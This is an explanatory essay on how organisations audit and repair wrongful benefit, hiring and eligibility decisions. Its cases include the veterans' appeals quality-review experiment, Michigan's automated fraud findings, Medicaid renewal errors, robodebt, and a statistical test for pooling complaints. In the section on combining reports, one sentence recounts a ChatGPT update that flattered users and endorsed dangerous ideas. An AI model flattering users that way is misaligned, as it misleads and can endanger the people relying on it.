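The strongest evidence on whether sampling improves the sampled decisions comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Veterans can appeal to the Board when VA refuses them a disability benefit. If the Board's judge also rules against them, they can appeal to a separate court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims.

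For many years the Board picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and sent them to a team of full-time attorneys for "quality review". When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the veteran received it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions the court sent back.

Because the selection was random, reviewed and unreviewed drafts differed only by chance. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used this as a natural experiment, with records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. If review had improved decisions, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed ones, and the court should have sent fewer back. The researchers found no appreciable effect on either.

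The sample was large enough to show a modest improvement. If the Board reviewed 5% of the cases, that is about 30,000 decisions. Suppose the court normally sends back 6% of all the Board's decisions, which is roughly the recent figure. The standard error for the reviewed group is then

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 30,000) ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points.

A fall from 6% to 5.5% would have been more than three standard errors.

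Quality review may still have helped some veterans. Some memos may have corrected mistakes that would never have reached the court, and a handful of corrections would not show up in an average over thousands of cases. But an organisation that pays experienced attorneys to check thousands of drafts would expect to see some effect.

The experiment tested a method of auditing in which reviewers check a random sample of decisions and report errors to whoever is responsible. Judges made the decisions, so the results don't show which mistakes software makes, but an organisation could audit software the same way and run into the same problems.

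### Why quality review changed so little

Ho and colleagues concluded from the Board's internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The same attorneys corrected errors and produced the Board's accuracy rate, so every error they reported made the Board look worse. For over a decade the Board told Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). The same researchers argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues) that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

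Two of the researchers report in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the attorneys found fault with a judge's reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court sent back or reversed three-quarters of them. By the court's standard, *s*, the share of errors that auditors recognise, was therefore about 17% for errors in reasoning.

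Such leniency limits how much the corrections can help. A reported accuracy of 94% means that the attorneys objected to six drafts in every 100. Even if the judges had corrected all six perfectly, the other 94 would have been issued unchanged, including many that the court would have sent back on appeal.

Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) warn in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* that pressure for a better accuracy figure can also make reviewers more lenient, without anyone deciding to lower the standard or changing the written rules. They suggest comparing the decisions that reviewers passed with those that nobody reviewed. If both groups do equally badly on appeal, a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a decision is correct. The benefits agency already records its appeals, so it could make this comparison with little extra work.

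David Ames, who co-wrote the study and used to run the review team, told Stanford News that he had found it hard to shake the suspicion that "our work was not benefiting veterans". One remedy would be for people outside the Board to measure its accuracy, so that the attorneys could report every error they found without lowering the accuracy figure.

### What GAO found in 2023

GAO examined the programme again a few years later. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) told Congress that the Board was sampling about 137 drafts a month under its old appeals process and 164 under a newer one. The Board decides around 100,000 appeals a year, so the attorneys reviewed fewer than 4% of them.

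The attorneys looked only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable", to respect the judges' independence. They could send the judge a memo only if a majority of the team and its chief agreed that an error was undebatable. The judge could then correct the error, ignore the memo or ask for it to be reconsidered. The Board didn't check whether judges had corrected their drafts before veterans received them, so it couldn't say how many decisions the programme had put right.

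In fiscal 2022 the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer process, or 8.1%. GAO applied that rate to all 23,529 decisions under the process and estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of them may have contained an error. Even if the judges corrected all 144, about 1,500 to 2,100 decisions would still have gone out with errors. Not all of these decisions reached the wrong result, because the Board also counts procedural and customer service errors that may not affect the outcome.

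One official calculated the accuracy rate, nobody checked the work, and the Board had lost the original data for two of the four years that GAO examined.

The Board has since required judges to say in writing whether they accept each memo and are addressing the error, according to GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*. The Board reported that judges rejected only 0.35% of the feedback between October 2023 and April 2024. That is encouraging for the veterans whose cases are in the sample, though a judge would struggle to reject feedback about an error that several attorneys have agreed is undebatable. In November 2025, GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open and was waiting for evidence that the new monitoring was in use.

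### Why the court's 80% is not an error rate

From fiscal 2019 to 2022, the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, by a former Board judge, gives a more recent figure of about 80%. These figures cover only appealed decisions, so they do not show that the Board gets four in five of all its decisions wrong.

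As in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, appealed decisions are not a random sample. The Board of Veterans' Appeals told GAO that veterans leave over 92% of its decisions unchallenged.

Sending a decision back also doesn't mean the veteran should have won. About three-quarters of the reasons the Board recorded were inadequate explanations, and a better explanation may lead to the same result. The Board says the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals.

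Many cases go back to the Board because the veteran's representative and VA's lawyers agree to return them, without a judge examining them. The Board argues that these agreements often have no bearing on the quality of its decision. Court officials told GAO that the agreements generally involve VA acknowledging a legal or factual error, or a need for more information. Their account seems more convincing, since VA's own lawyers have to sign the agreement.

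If veterans appeal 8% of decisions and the court sends back 80% of those, it sends back about 6.4% of all decisions. That isn't the error rate either, because it leaves out errors in decisions that weren't appealed. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite evidence from the Board experiment that errors were about as common in those decisions as in decisions generally. Estimating the true rate would require applying the court's standard to a random sample, which the Board's attorneys were not doing.

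### Michigan's false fraud findings

People in Michigan eventually got thousands of wrongful decisions reversed, but not through a routine audit. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' statements with employers' wage records. When the two didn't match, the software could issue a fraud accusation and then a ruling against the claimant without anyone at the agency looking at the case.

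The software sent the claimant a questionnaire and gave her ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. A fraud finding could mean repaying the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later re-examined its findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and announced the results in August 2017:

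| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but the agency didn't assign cases to the two groups at random, so staff involvement may not explain the difference. Staff may have dealt with different kinds of cases, such as those in which the claimant had answered the questionnaire and there was some evidence to consider.

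The table also leaves out the accusations that staff dismissed, because these never became fraud findings, so it can't be used to work out how many false accusations staff caught. Suppose the software makes 1,000 accusations and 850 are false. If staff dismiss 732 of the false ones and none of the true ones, 118 false findings and 150 true ones remain. In that case, 44% of the findings are wrong, although staff caught 86% of the false accusations. If staff instead received a batch in which 44% of the accusations were false and approved them all, the table would look the same, but staff would have caught none of the false accusations.

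Wage averaging makes the reversals harder to interpret. Employers report wages by the quarter, and the software could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks, much as robodebt did with a year's income. A woman who worked for five weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight would seem to have hidden earnings in every week she claimed.

A reviewer would have to reverse a finding that rested only on an average, because an average is not evidence of what the woman earned in a particular week. Lack of support is reason enough to reverse a finding that carries a fourfold penalty, even though some claimants may have hidden earnings. The reversals therefore show how often the agency lacked support for a fraud finding, which isn't quite the same as how many claimants had reported everything correctly.

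Claimants could appeal from the start, but each appeal could correct only one case, and only if the claimant learned of the finding in time. Lawyers and claimants sued in federal court in April 2015 and in state court that September. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, before Michigan's auditor general published an audit of MiDAS in early 2016.

Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed the state to re-examine the old cases. In December 2016 the agency disclosed that 93% of the 22,427 automated findings it had checked were wrong. It settled the federal lawsuit in early 2017 and finished the wider re-examination that summer. In the state lawsuit, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

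A small sample would have been enough to discover this fault. If 85% of the automated findings were unsupported, an auditor who re-decided two of them at random had a 98% chance (1 − 0.15²) of finding at least one. Ten cases would have left little doubt that something was badly wrong. Each month of delay added roughly 1,550 unsupported findings. However, the auditor would have had to ask for weekly pay records instead of checking the software's averages.

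### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of software that employers use to choose people for jobs and promotions, but these audits were never designed to find individual errors. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they are using it. Employers who don't comply can face civil penalties.

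The published audits compare groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects and divides each share by the highest one. If the software selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio.

A rejected woman can learn from the audit that the software selected women less often than men, but not whether it should have selected her. She couldn't learn that from a good ratio either, because software that picked 20% of the men and 20% of the women by lottery would get a perfect ratio of 1 while rejecting many of the best candidates.

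Enforcement of the law has also been weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it, and the New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. In the December 2025 audit, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that city staff found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 that the city had missed.

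These were potential breaches of the duties to audit and disclose, not wrongful rejections. The state's auditors were reviewing how the city checked employers' audits of their software, and no one at any stage reconsidered an individual job application.

Individual complaints can't catch the wrongful decisions that audits miss if people don't know that software has assessed them. In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office explained that the city had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish their audits. As a result, applicants often didn't know that employers were using AI. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires the city to study how such tools affect employees, which may produce better statistics but won't reopen rejected applications.

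### Automated payments to veterans' families

Two recent audits of VA software come closer to what a wronged claimant needs, because the auditors checked individual claims against the law. The first concerns monthly payments to families of veterans who died because of their military service. The software reads documents such as death certificates, applies fixed rules and can grant a claim on its own. Claims it can't grant go to staff.

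The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024. The auditors estimated that nearly all the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. Most of the grants still had enough evidence to support them, but at least 2%, or about 160, led to improper payments totalling at least $2.7 million. In some of these cases, the software had not verified that the claimant was eligible. In others, no medical evidence linked the veteran's death to a disability from military service.

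VA's own quality checks were poorly suited to finding such faults. The checklist for claims decided by people covered the evidence and whether the overall decision was appropriate. Staff used a different checklist for automated claims, which mostly covered whether the software had read the data correctly and followed its rules. An automated claim could therefore pass if the software had correctly applied a rule that omitted a legal requirement.

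The inspector general's staff told VA their preliminary findings in March 2025. VA responded that month by deleting from its manual the requirement for a long written explanation, which many automated decisions had lacked. That may have been a sensible simplification, but it meant future audits would no longer count the lack of a long explanation as an error, and it did not change any past decision. The auditors then reviewed 20 automated decisions from September and October 2025 and found errors similar to those they had already reported.

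The audit's three recommendations concern VA's processes, guidance and compliance with the law. They could prevent future errors, but improving a rule doesn't by itself reopen claims decided under the old one.

The second audit, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025), is a partial counterexample because it led to payments for individual families. It examined software that processes claims for burial costs. A law that took effect in January 2023 entitled more families to reimbursement for transporting a veteran's remains, but VA had not updated the software to send those claims to staff. Auditors sampled 150 claims that the software had completed between January 2023 and March 2024. They estimated that 83% of 12,500 claims contained an error and that about 2,000 families were underpaid by a total of $1.9 million.

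VA agreed with the auditors about the errors in the sample and corrected them by the end of January 2025. If the underpayment rate in the sample matched the auditors' overall estimate, about 24 of the 150 families had been underpaid. The average underpayment was around $950. The auditors made two recommendations, which were to make VA's manual consistent and to make the software follow it. They did not recommend that VA look for the other underpaid families, whom they estimated at nearly 2,000.

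VA did search for a different group of families, though an audit did not prompt the search. In March 2023 VA's lawyers pointed out that the new law covered more people than the benefits staff had realised. VA changed the software that August and identified about 5,600 earlier claims in which it might have wrongly refused transport costs, and staff reviewed them. By the time the inspector general's team examined its sample, VA had already paid the families whose claims the software had refused too early.

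Fixed rules made that search easier because the same rule applied to everyone affected during a known period. The search may be harder with newer software. Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told Congress that VA is exploring generative AI for tasks including preliminary decisions on disability claims, and warned that even VA might have trouble detecting the AI's errors.

### When an audit changes a decision

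In these cases, correcting large numbers of decisions took more than a routine audit. In Michigan it took lawsuits and pressure from a member of Congress, and at VA it took legal advice about a new law. When auditors did get decisions corrected, most were in the sample they had reviewed. This is a small set of cases, and organisations that correct decisions after an internal audit may never publish the fact. But an organisation shouldn't assume that measuring an error rate will lead anyone to look for the people affected by the errors.

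The clearest examples of routine checks that change individual decisions come from the Social Security Administration. Ho, Marcus and Ray describe how its staff randomly sample cases at several stages before a decision is final and check whether the evidence supports the draft. The agency can therefore correct a mistake before the claimant receives the decision. Its reviews of disability approvals also let it correct mistakes before claimants receive the decisions, though it chooses those cases mainly by risk.

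| Check | Did it measure an error rate? | Did it correct sampled decisions? | Did it lead to a search for others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' appeals, quality review | Yes, by a lenient standard | Sometimes, but with no measurable effect on appeals | No sign of one |
| New York City bias audits | No, they compare selection rates | No | No |
| VA death benefits audit, 2026 | Yes | Not among its recommendations | Not among its recommendations |
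| VA burial claims audit, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No, an earlier search had another cause |
| Social Security checks before payment | Yes | Yes | Not their purpose |

The Board of Veterans' Appeals also checked decisions before they took effect, so checking early isn't enough on its own. The Board's attorneys could only advise a judge, who was free to ignore them. Social Security's reviewers can stop an approval they think is wrong by sending it back to the state before any money goes out. No experiment like the one at the Board shows how much the Social Security reviews improve accuracy overall.

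Auditors can also return later to check whether an organisation has kept its promises. On its podcast, *Veteran Oversight Now*, the VA Office of Inspector General described checking on veterans whose claims VA had refused too early. Their illnesses may have been linked to burn pits, the open fires in which the military disposed of waste. VA had not taken all the corrective action it should have for these veterans. An audit of only VA's current error rate would have missed this, because the refusals were in the past.

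## Repairing wrongful decisions once an error is found

In a normal month, the benefits agency's auditors find about three wrongful decisions and its appeals officers correct about 20. Staff should use the auditors' findings to identify every claimant with the same problem, including those outside the audit sample. The appeals officers should tell whoever maintains the software what went wrong, because otherwise it will repeat the mistake the next month.

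### How to run a look-back

A look-back is a search of past decisions for everyone affected by a fault, so that the organisation can reopen their cases. It has seven steps:

1. Find the cause. Staff trace each wrong decision to the document, data source or rule that produced it.
2. Define who is affected. The definition should follow from the cause, such as "everyone whose payslip had this layout", and not from who complained.
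3. Search the records for everyone who fits the definition.
4. Suspend enforcement against them. The agency stops collecting debts and cutting payments until someone has decided their cases again.
5. Reopen the cases without waiting for appeals, since most wronged people never appeal.
6. Tell each person what went wrong, pay what she is owed and compensate her for other losses.
7. Check the repair on a fresh sample.

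If the search will take weeks, the agency should suspend enforcement as soon as it knows the cause. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian public inquiry, recommended a similar rule for individual disputes, under which staff should not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is reviewing or disputing it, unless a law expressly allows it.

### Three errors with one cause

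Suppose the agency's auditors compare the three errors they found and see that the software misread a payslip each time. All three payslips came from one payroll company, which changed its layout five months ago. The new layout prints reimbursed expenses beside wages, and the software counts both as income.

Three errors are enough to justify investigating the layout as a cause. If it caused only a third of the agency's errors, three errors drawn at random would all come from it about one time in 27. But a sample of 300 is too small to show how many people the agency has wronged, so the agency has to search its records.

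It made 100,000 decisions in those five months. Its records show which company issued each payslip, and the search finds 1,500 claims with the new layout. Staff decide them all again, which takes ten full-time reviewers a month at an hour per claim. They find that 750 of the original decisions were wrong. The other 750 claimants had no expenses on their payslips, so the fault did not harm them.

Correcting only the sampled claims would have helped three people instead of 750. If each of the 750 lost £250, the agency owes them £187,500. It should also ask them about bank charges and rent arrears, but it shouldn't make anyone prove the original mistake, because its staff have already established it.

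The agency can check by computer that all 750 payments arrived, but showing that the search missed nobody is harder. Suppose auditors draw 300 of the 98,500 claims outside the search and find no misread expenses. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 985 people, which is more than the search found. They would learn more by sampling claims that resemble the affected ones, such as those with payslips from other companies that print expenses. They should also sample new decisions after the repair, in case the programmer has introduced a different error.

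### The records a look-back needs

The search was manageable because the agency had recorded who issued each payslip. Without that record, staff would have had to open all 100,000 files. Even at ten minutes each, this would have occupied about 111 full-time reviewers for a month. The agency can't create such records after it discovers a fault, so it has to decide in advance what to keep.

| Record | What it allows staff to do |
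|---|---|
| Original documents and the figures the software took from them | Confirm that the software misread something |
| Software version, data sources and rules behind each decision | Find every decision that the fault could have changed |
| Corrections by reviewers and tribunals, with reasons | Notice that separate cases have the same cause |
| Later deductions, penalties and debt collection | Stop enforcement and calculate each person's loss |
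| Contact and payment details | Reach people and pay them |

The agency should keep these records for at least as long as a fault could plausibly go unnoticed. If it deletes payslips after a year, a monthly audit is little help to someone wronged two years ago.

### The 2023 Medicaid renewal fault

US states carried out a very large repair of this kind in 2023 in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. States run Medicaid under the supervision of the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). During the pandemic, they kept people enrolled in return for extra federal money, but from April 2023 they could again remove people who no longer qualified.

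Before asking someone to fill out a renewal form, a state must try to renew their coverage using information it already has, such as wage records. It must do this separately for each household member, because children often qualify when their parents don't. In most states the income limit for adults is 133% of the federal poverty level or lower, while the median limit for children is 255%. In a family at 200%, the child would usually qualify but the parent wouldn't.

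Some states' software checked each household's eligibility as a unit. If it couldn't renew the parent's coverage, it sent the family a form, and if nobody returned the form, the state ended everyone's coverage. A reviewer who opened the child's file would have seen an unreturned form and might well have accepted that as a valid reason. To find the mistake, she would have had to ask whether the state needed the form at all.

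On 30 August 2023, in CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), the agency told every state to test its software and report any fault by 13 September. CHIP is a related insurance programme for children. States with the fault had to do the following:

- stop removing the people at risk until they had a safeguard in place;
- restore cover to everyone they had wrongly removed, back to the day it ended;
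- tell those people, and explain how to get unpaid medical bills covered;
- repair the software, and meanwhile use a stopgap such as checking families by hand.

States could not ask people for proof that they had been eligible during the gap. If a state couldn't quickly work out which members of a household it had wronged, it had to reinstate the whole household. This probably covered some parents who didn't qualify, but that was reasonable, because the alternative was to leave eligible children uninsured while staff sorted through the records.

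Three weeks after the letter, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that 30 states (29 states and the District of Columbia, according to CBS News) had reported the fault and that nearly 500,000 people would regain cover. GAO's *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024) later reported that about 420,000 people in 28 states had lost cover because of the fault. CMS officials said that all of them had it back by January 2024. Another state had corrected the problem before anyone lost cover.

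Routine oversight had not found the fault earlier. According to GAO, states had been breaking long-standing renewal rules without CMS noticing, and some mistakenly believed they complied. Illinois, for example, had not read federal guidance as requiring a check of each individual, so it programmed its software to check households. An auditor who compared that software with the state's own specification would have found nothing wrong.

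The look-back also depended on states examining themselves. Texas and Florida assured CMS that they already checked individuals correctly, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). Even if that was true, CMS found other software errors in Texas after outside groups raised concerns. Those errors had removed about 100,000 eligible people, in some cases by ending their cover without processing the forms they had returned.

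In late 2023 CMS began auditing removals of infants and children from coverage in ten states, which is closer to the fresh sample that a look-back requires. By April 2024 some states had permanently fixed their software, while others were still doing the individual checks by hand. Restoring coverage could pay for past doctor's visits but couldn't make up for visits that families had put off because they were uninsured.

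### Robodebt

Under Australia's robodebt scheme, people won individual cases, but the government kept using the method that had wronged them. The scheme inferred debts from averaged yearly income, and anyone who couldn't disprove a debt had to repay it. It pursued supposed overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so people might have needed payslips at least five years old.

The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy.

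| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | DSS receives legal advice that averaging may not be consistent with social security law |
| 2015 | A Cabinet committee approves the scheme, and DHS starts a pilot |
| 2016 | The appeals tribunal starts questioning the legal basis for averaging |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman concludes that the scheme is consistent with the law |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging are unlawful |
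| November 2019 | The government says it will no longer raise debts from averaged income alone |
| 2020 | The government settles a class action and decides to cancel the debts |

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could decide a welfare case afresh. According to Shorten's *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, its first decisions against averaging came in 2016. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that the government could not legally enforce robodebts. The official who ran DHS's internal reviews later admitted she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

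The scheme continued partly because one official missed a document, but the Royal Commission also found that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning" in such rulings, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Neither department appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the cases public, so outsiders couldn't see how often the government was losing. When DHS accepted a defeat, it gave up only one person's debt, whereas an appeal could have put the whole scheme at risk.

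The departments also had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions and bringing important ones to senior officials, according to a passage of the Royal Commission's report reproduced in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). In the class action, the Federal Court similarly said that the government should have heeded the rulings or, if it disagreed, appealed so that a court could settle the question. A department may disagree with a tribunal, but it shouldn't pay the person who won and keep treating everyone else in the way the tribunal rejected.

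The Commonwealth Ombudsman now recommends that agencies report to senior executives every quarter on trends in tribunal cases, including how often the tribunal overturns their decisions and how often they settle. Settlements matter because an agency that settles every case it expects to lose may never receive an adverse ruling.

DSS's earlier practices may persist. In August 2024, a tribunal decision cast doubt on the legal certainty of a separate method, called income apportionment. Two months later, DSS said it would review debts affected by that method using its own interpretation of the law.

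### Why the Ombudsman did not stop robodebt

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about government agencies and can also open investigations independently. It began investigating robodebt in January 2017, after months of public criticism, and DHS paused the scheme. When the Ombudsman concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law, DHS restarted it, and it ran for more than two more years.

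In the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), a deputy commissioner found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. DHS had assured Wilson in 2015 that it would not use averaging, and she later discovered that it had. In 2017, she withheld this and supported DHS's position that the scheme was lawful.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission also found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It called both officials' conduct serious corrupt conduct but did not refer them for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It found that the other four people it investigated, including the former minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

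The Royal Commissioner wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023). The later investigation gives more weight to honest mistakes. Staff had long averaged income as a last resort after looking for better evidence, and some officials sincerely believed robodebt was no different in principle. But under robodebt, DHS no longer sought that evidence from employers or other third parties before averaging.

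Several proposed remedies would make it harder for an agency to control what its overseers know. The National Anti-Corruption Commission favours requiring a written opinion from an independent lawyer before Cabinet considers such a scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments be legally required to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman have stronger powers to obtain information. By February 2026 the government had implemented both recommendations. An Ombudsman can also collect rulings directly from the tribunal, without relying on a department to mention them.

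The government eventually cancelled every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging and repaid what it had collected, whether or not the person had appealed. It identified the affected people by the cause of the error, which DHS could have done in 2017. Michigan took the same approach when it re-examined its automated fraud findings.

### Combining individual reports

Robodebt's victims each knew about their own debt, but few could have known how many others had the same problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people affected by a particular system report what happened to them, and that an administrator combine the reports to look for patterns. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system or an outside body.

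This sometimes happens informally on social media. In April 2025, users complained online that an update to ChatGPT had made it flatter them and endorse dangerous ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. But Dai and colleagues point out that this works best for faults that make popular posts. Complaints about a system misreading a payslip's layout are unlikely to spread widely.

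An administrator who has received many complaints needs to know when a pattern in them is more than chance. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) offers a test for this. The administrator chooses a factor, β, and looks for groups whose share of the complaints is more than β times their share of everyone who dealt with the system.

Reports arrive one at a time, and someone who applies an ordinary test after each one will sooner or later get a false alarm. One version of their method avoids this by treating the reports as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that each new report will come from a certain group. After each report, her money is multiplied by

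1 + *λ* × (*x* − *βm*).

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, *m* is the group's share of the population, and *λ* is her stake, between 0 and 1. If the group's share of reports is no more than *βm*, she can't expect to make money. Large winnings are therefore evidence that its share of reports is above *βm*.

Suppose the benefits agency watches the 5% of claimants who have an unusual type of employment contract and sets β at 1.5, so that *βm* is 7.5%. With the maximum stake, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.925 when a complaint comes from the group and by 0.925 when it doesn't. If the group's true share is 7.5% or less, she has at most a 1-in-400 chance of ever reaching £400. The agency can therefore watch 20 groups, each with an alarm at £400, and the chance of any false alarm stays at or below 5% however long the monitoring continues. The real test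 adjusts the stake as reports arrive.

Suppose a fault makes 10% of the decisions about this group wrong, compared with 1% for everyone else. Each month, one wronged person in ten complains, as do 80 people whose decisions were correct, spread evenly among the claimants. The group then makes about 14 of the 109 monthly complaints, or 13%. The alarm would go off after roughly 370 complaints, or about three and a half months. Monthly audits of 300 claims drawn from everyone would take nearly seven months on average, because each has only a 15% chance of detecting this fault. Oversampling the group would be faster than either method, but auditors would have to review more of its claims, whereas complaints arrive without that extra work.

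### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed in the reports in the order they arrived. The first alarm was for men aged 18 to 29, a group that later research confirmed was at higher risk. It came after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the version of the test and the value of β. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, though published case studies could have suggested it at the time.

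The second trial used 2019 records of about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large US lenders. An applicant counted as harmed if refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No real reports existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated three patterns of reporting among refused applicants. The table gives results for the betting version, averaged over 100 random orderings. "Relative harm" is the rate of such refusals in the first group flagged, divided by the average rate.

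| Who reports a refusal | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative harm, β = 1.2 | Reports needed, β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 |

The flagged groups really had suffered more of these refusals, even when most reports came from people with weaker applications. But a stricter threshold required many times more reports. At about 100 complaints a month, the benefits agency would need nearly four years to collect 4,629 reports and almost 14 years to collect 16,425. The researchers suggest starting with a low β and raising it later.

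A faster version of the test needed far fewer reports but was more prone to misleading results. With β at 1.6 and most reports coming from people with poor finances, it raised its first alarm after an average of 271 reports. The groups it flagged had received only 5% more of these refusals than average.

### When some people complain more than others

The test measures who reports, which may differ from who suffers harm. If a group files at most *b* times as many reports per harmful event as the population does on average, a flag at β means the group's rate of harm is at least β/*b* times the average. For example, a flag at 1.75 with *b* at 1.25 implies a rate at least 1.4 times the average. In the mortgage simulation, *b* reached 2.7 for one group when people with poor finances reported most. For that group, even a flag at 1.8 would not establish an above-average rate of harm, because 1.8/2.7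 is less than 1.

Usually nobody knows *b*, so a flag is a reason to audit the group, and the auditors still have to decide cases from the original evidence.

Underreporting is a more serious problem for a benefits agency. Suppose people with the unusual contract are half as likely to complain as others, perhaps because they work long shifts or fear losing their benefits. They would then make only 7 of 102 complaints a month, or 6.9%. That is below the 7.5% line, so the test would have at most a 1-in-400 chance of ever flagging them, even though the agency wrongs 100 of them every month. A random audit that oversampled the group would almost certainly catch the fault.

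Comparing groups also won't reveal a fault that harms everyone equally, because each group's share of the complaints stays the same. So the agency should sort complaints by features of the case, such as the payroll company or the rule the software applied, as well as by features of the person. For robodebt, one obvious feature would have been income that varied from fortnight to fortnight.

Even that would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on the result. Under Dai and colleagues' definition of a reporting system, certain patterns lead the administrator to act. The benefits agency could decide in advance that a flagged group gets an audit within two weeks, and that a confirmed fault starts a look-back. It should give someone outside the team that runs the software the authority to order both.
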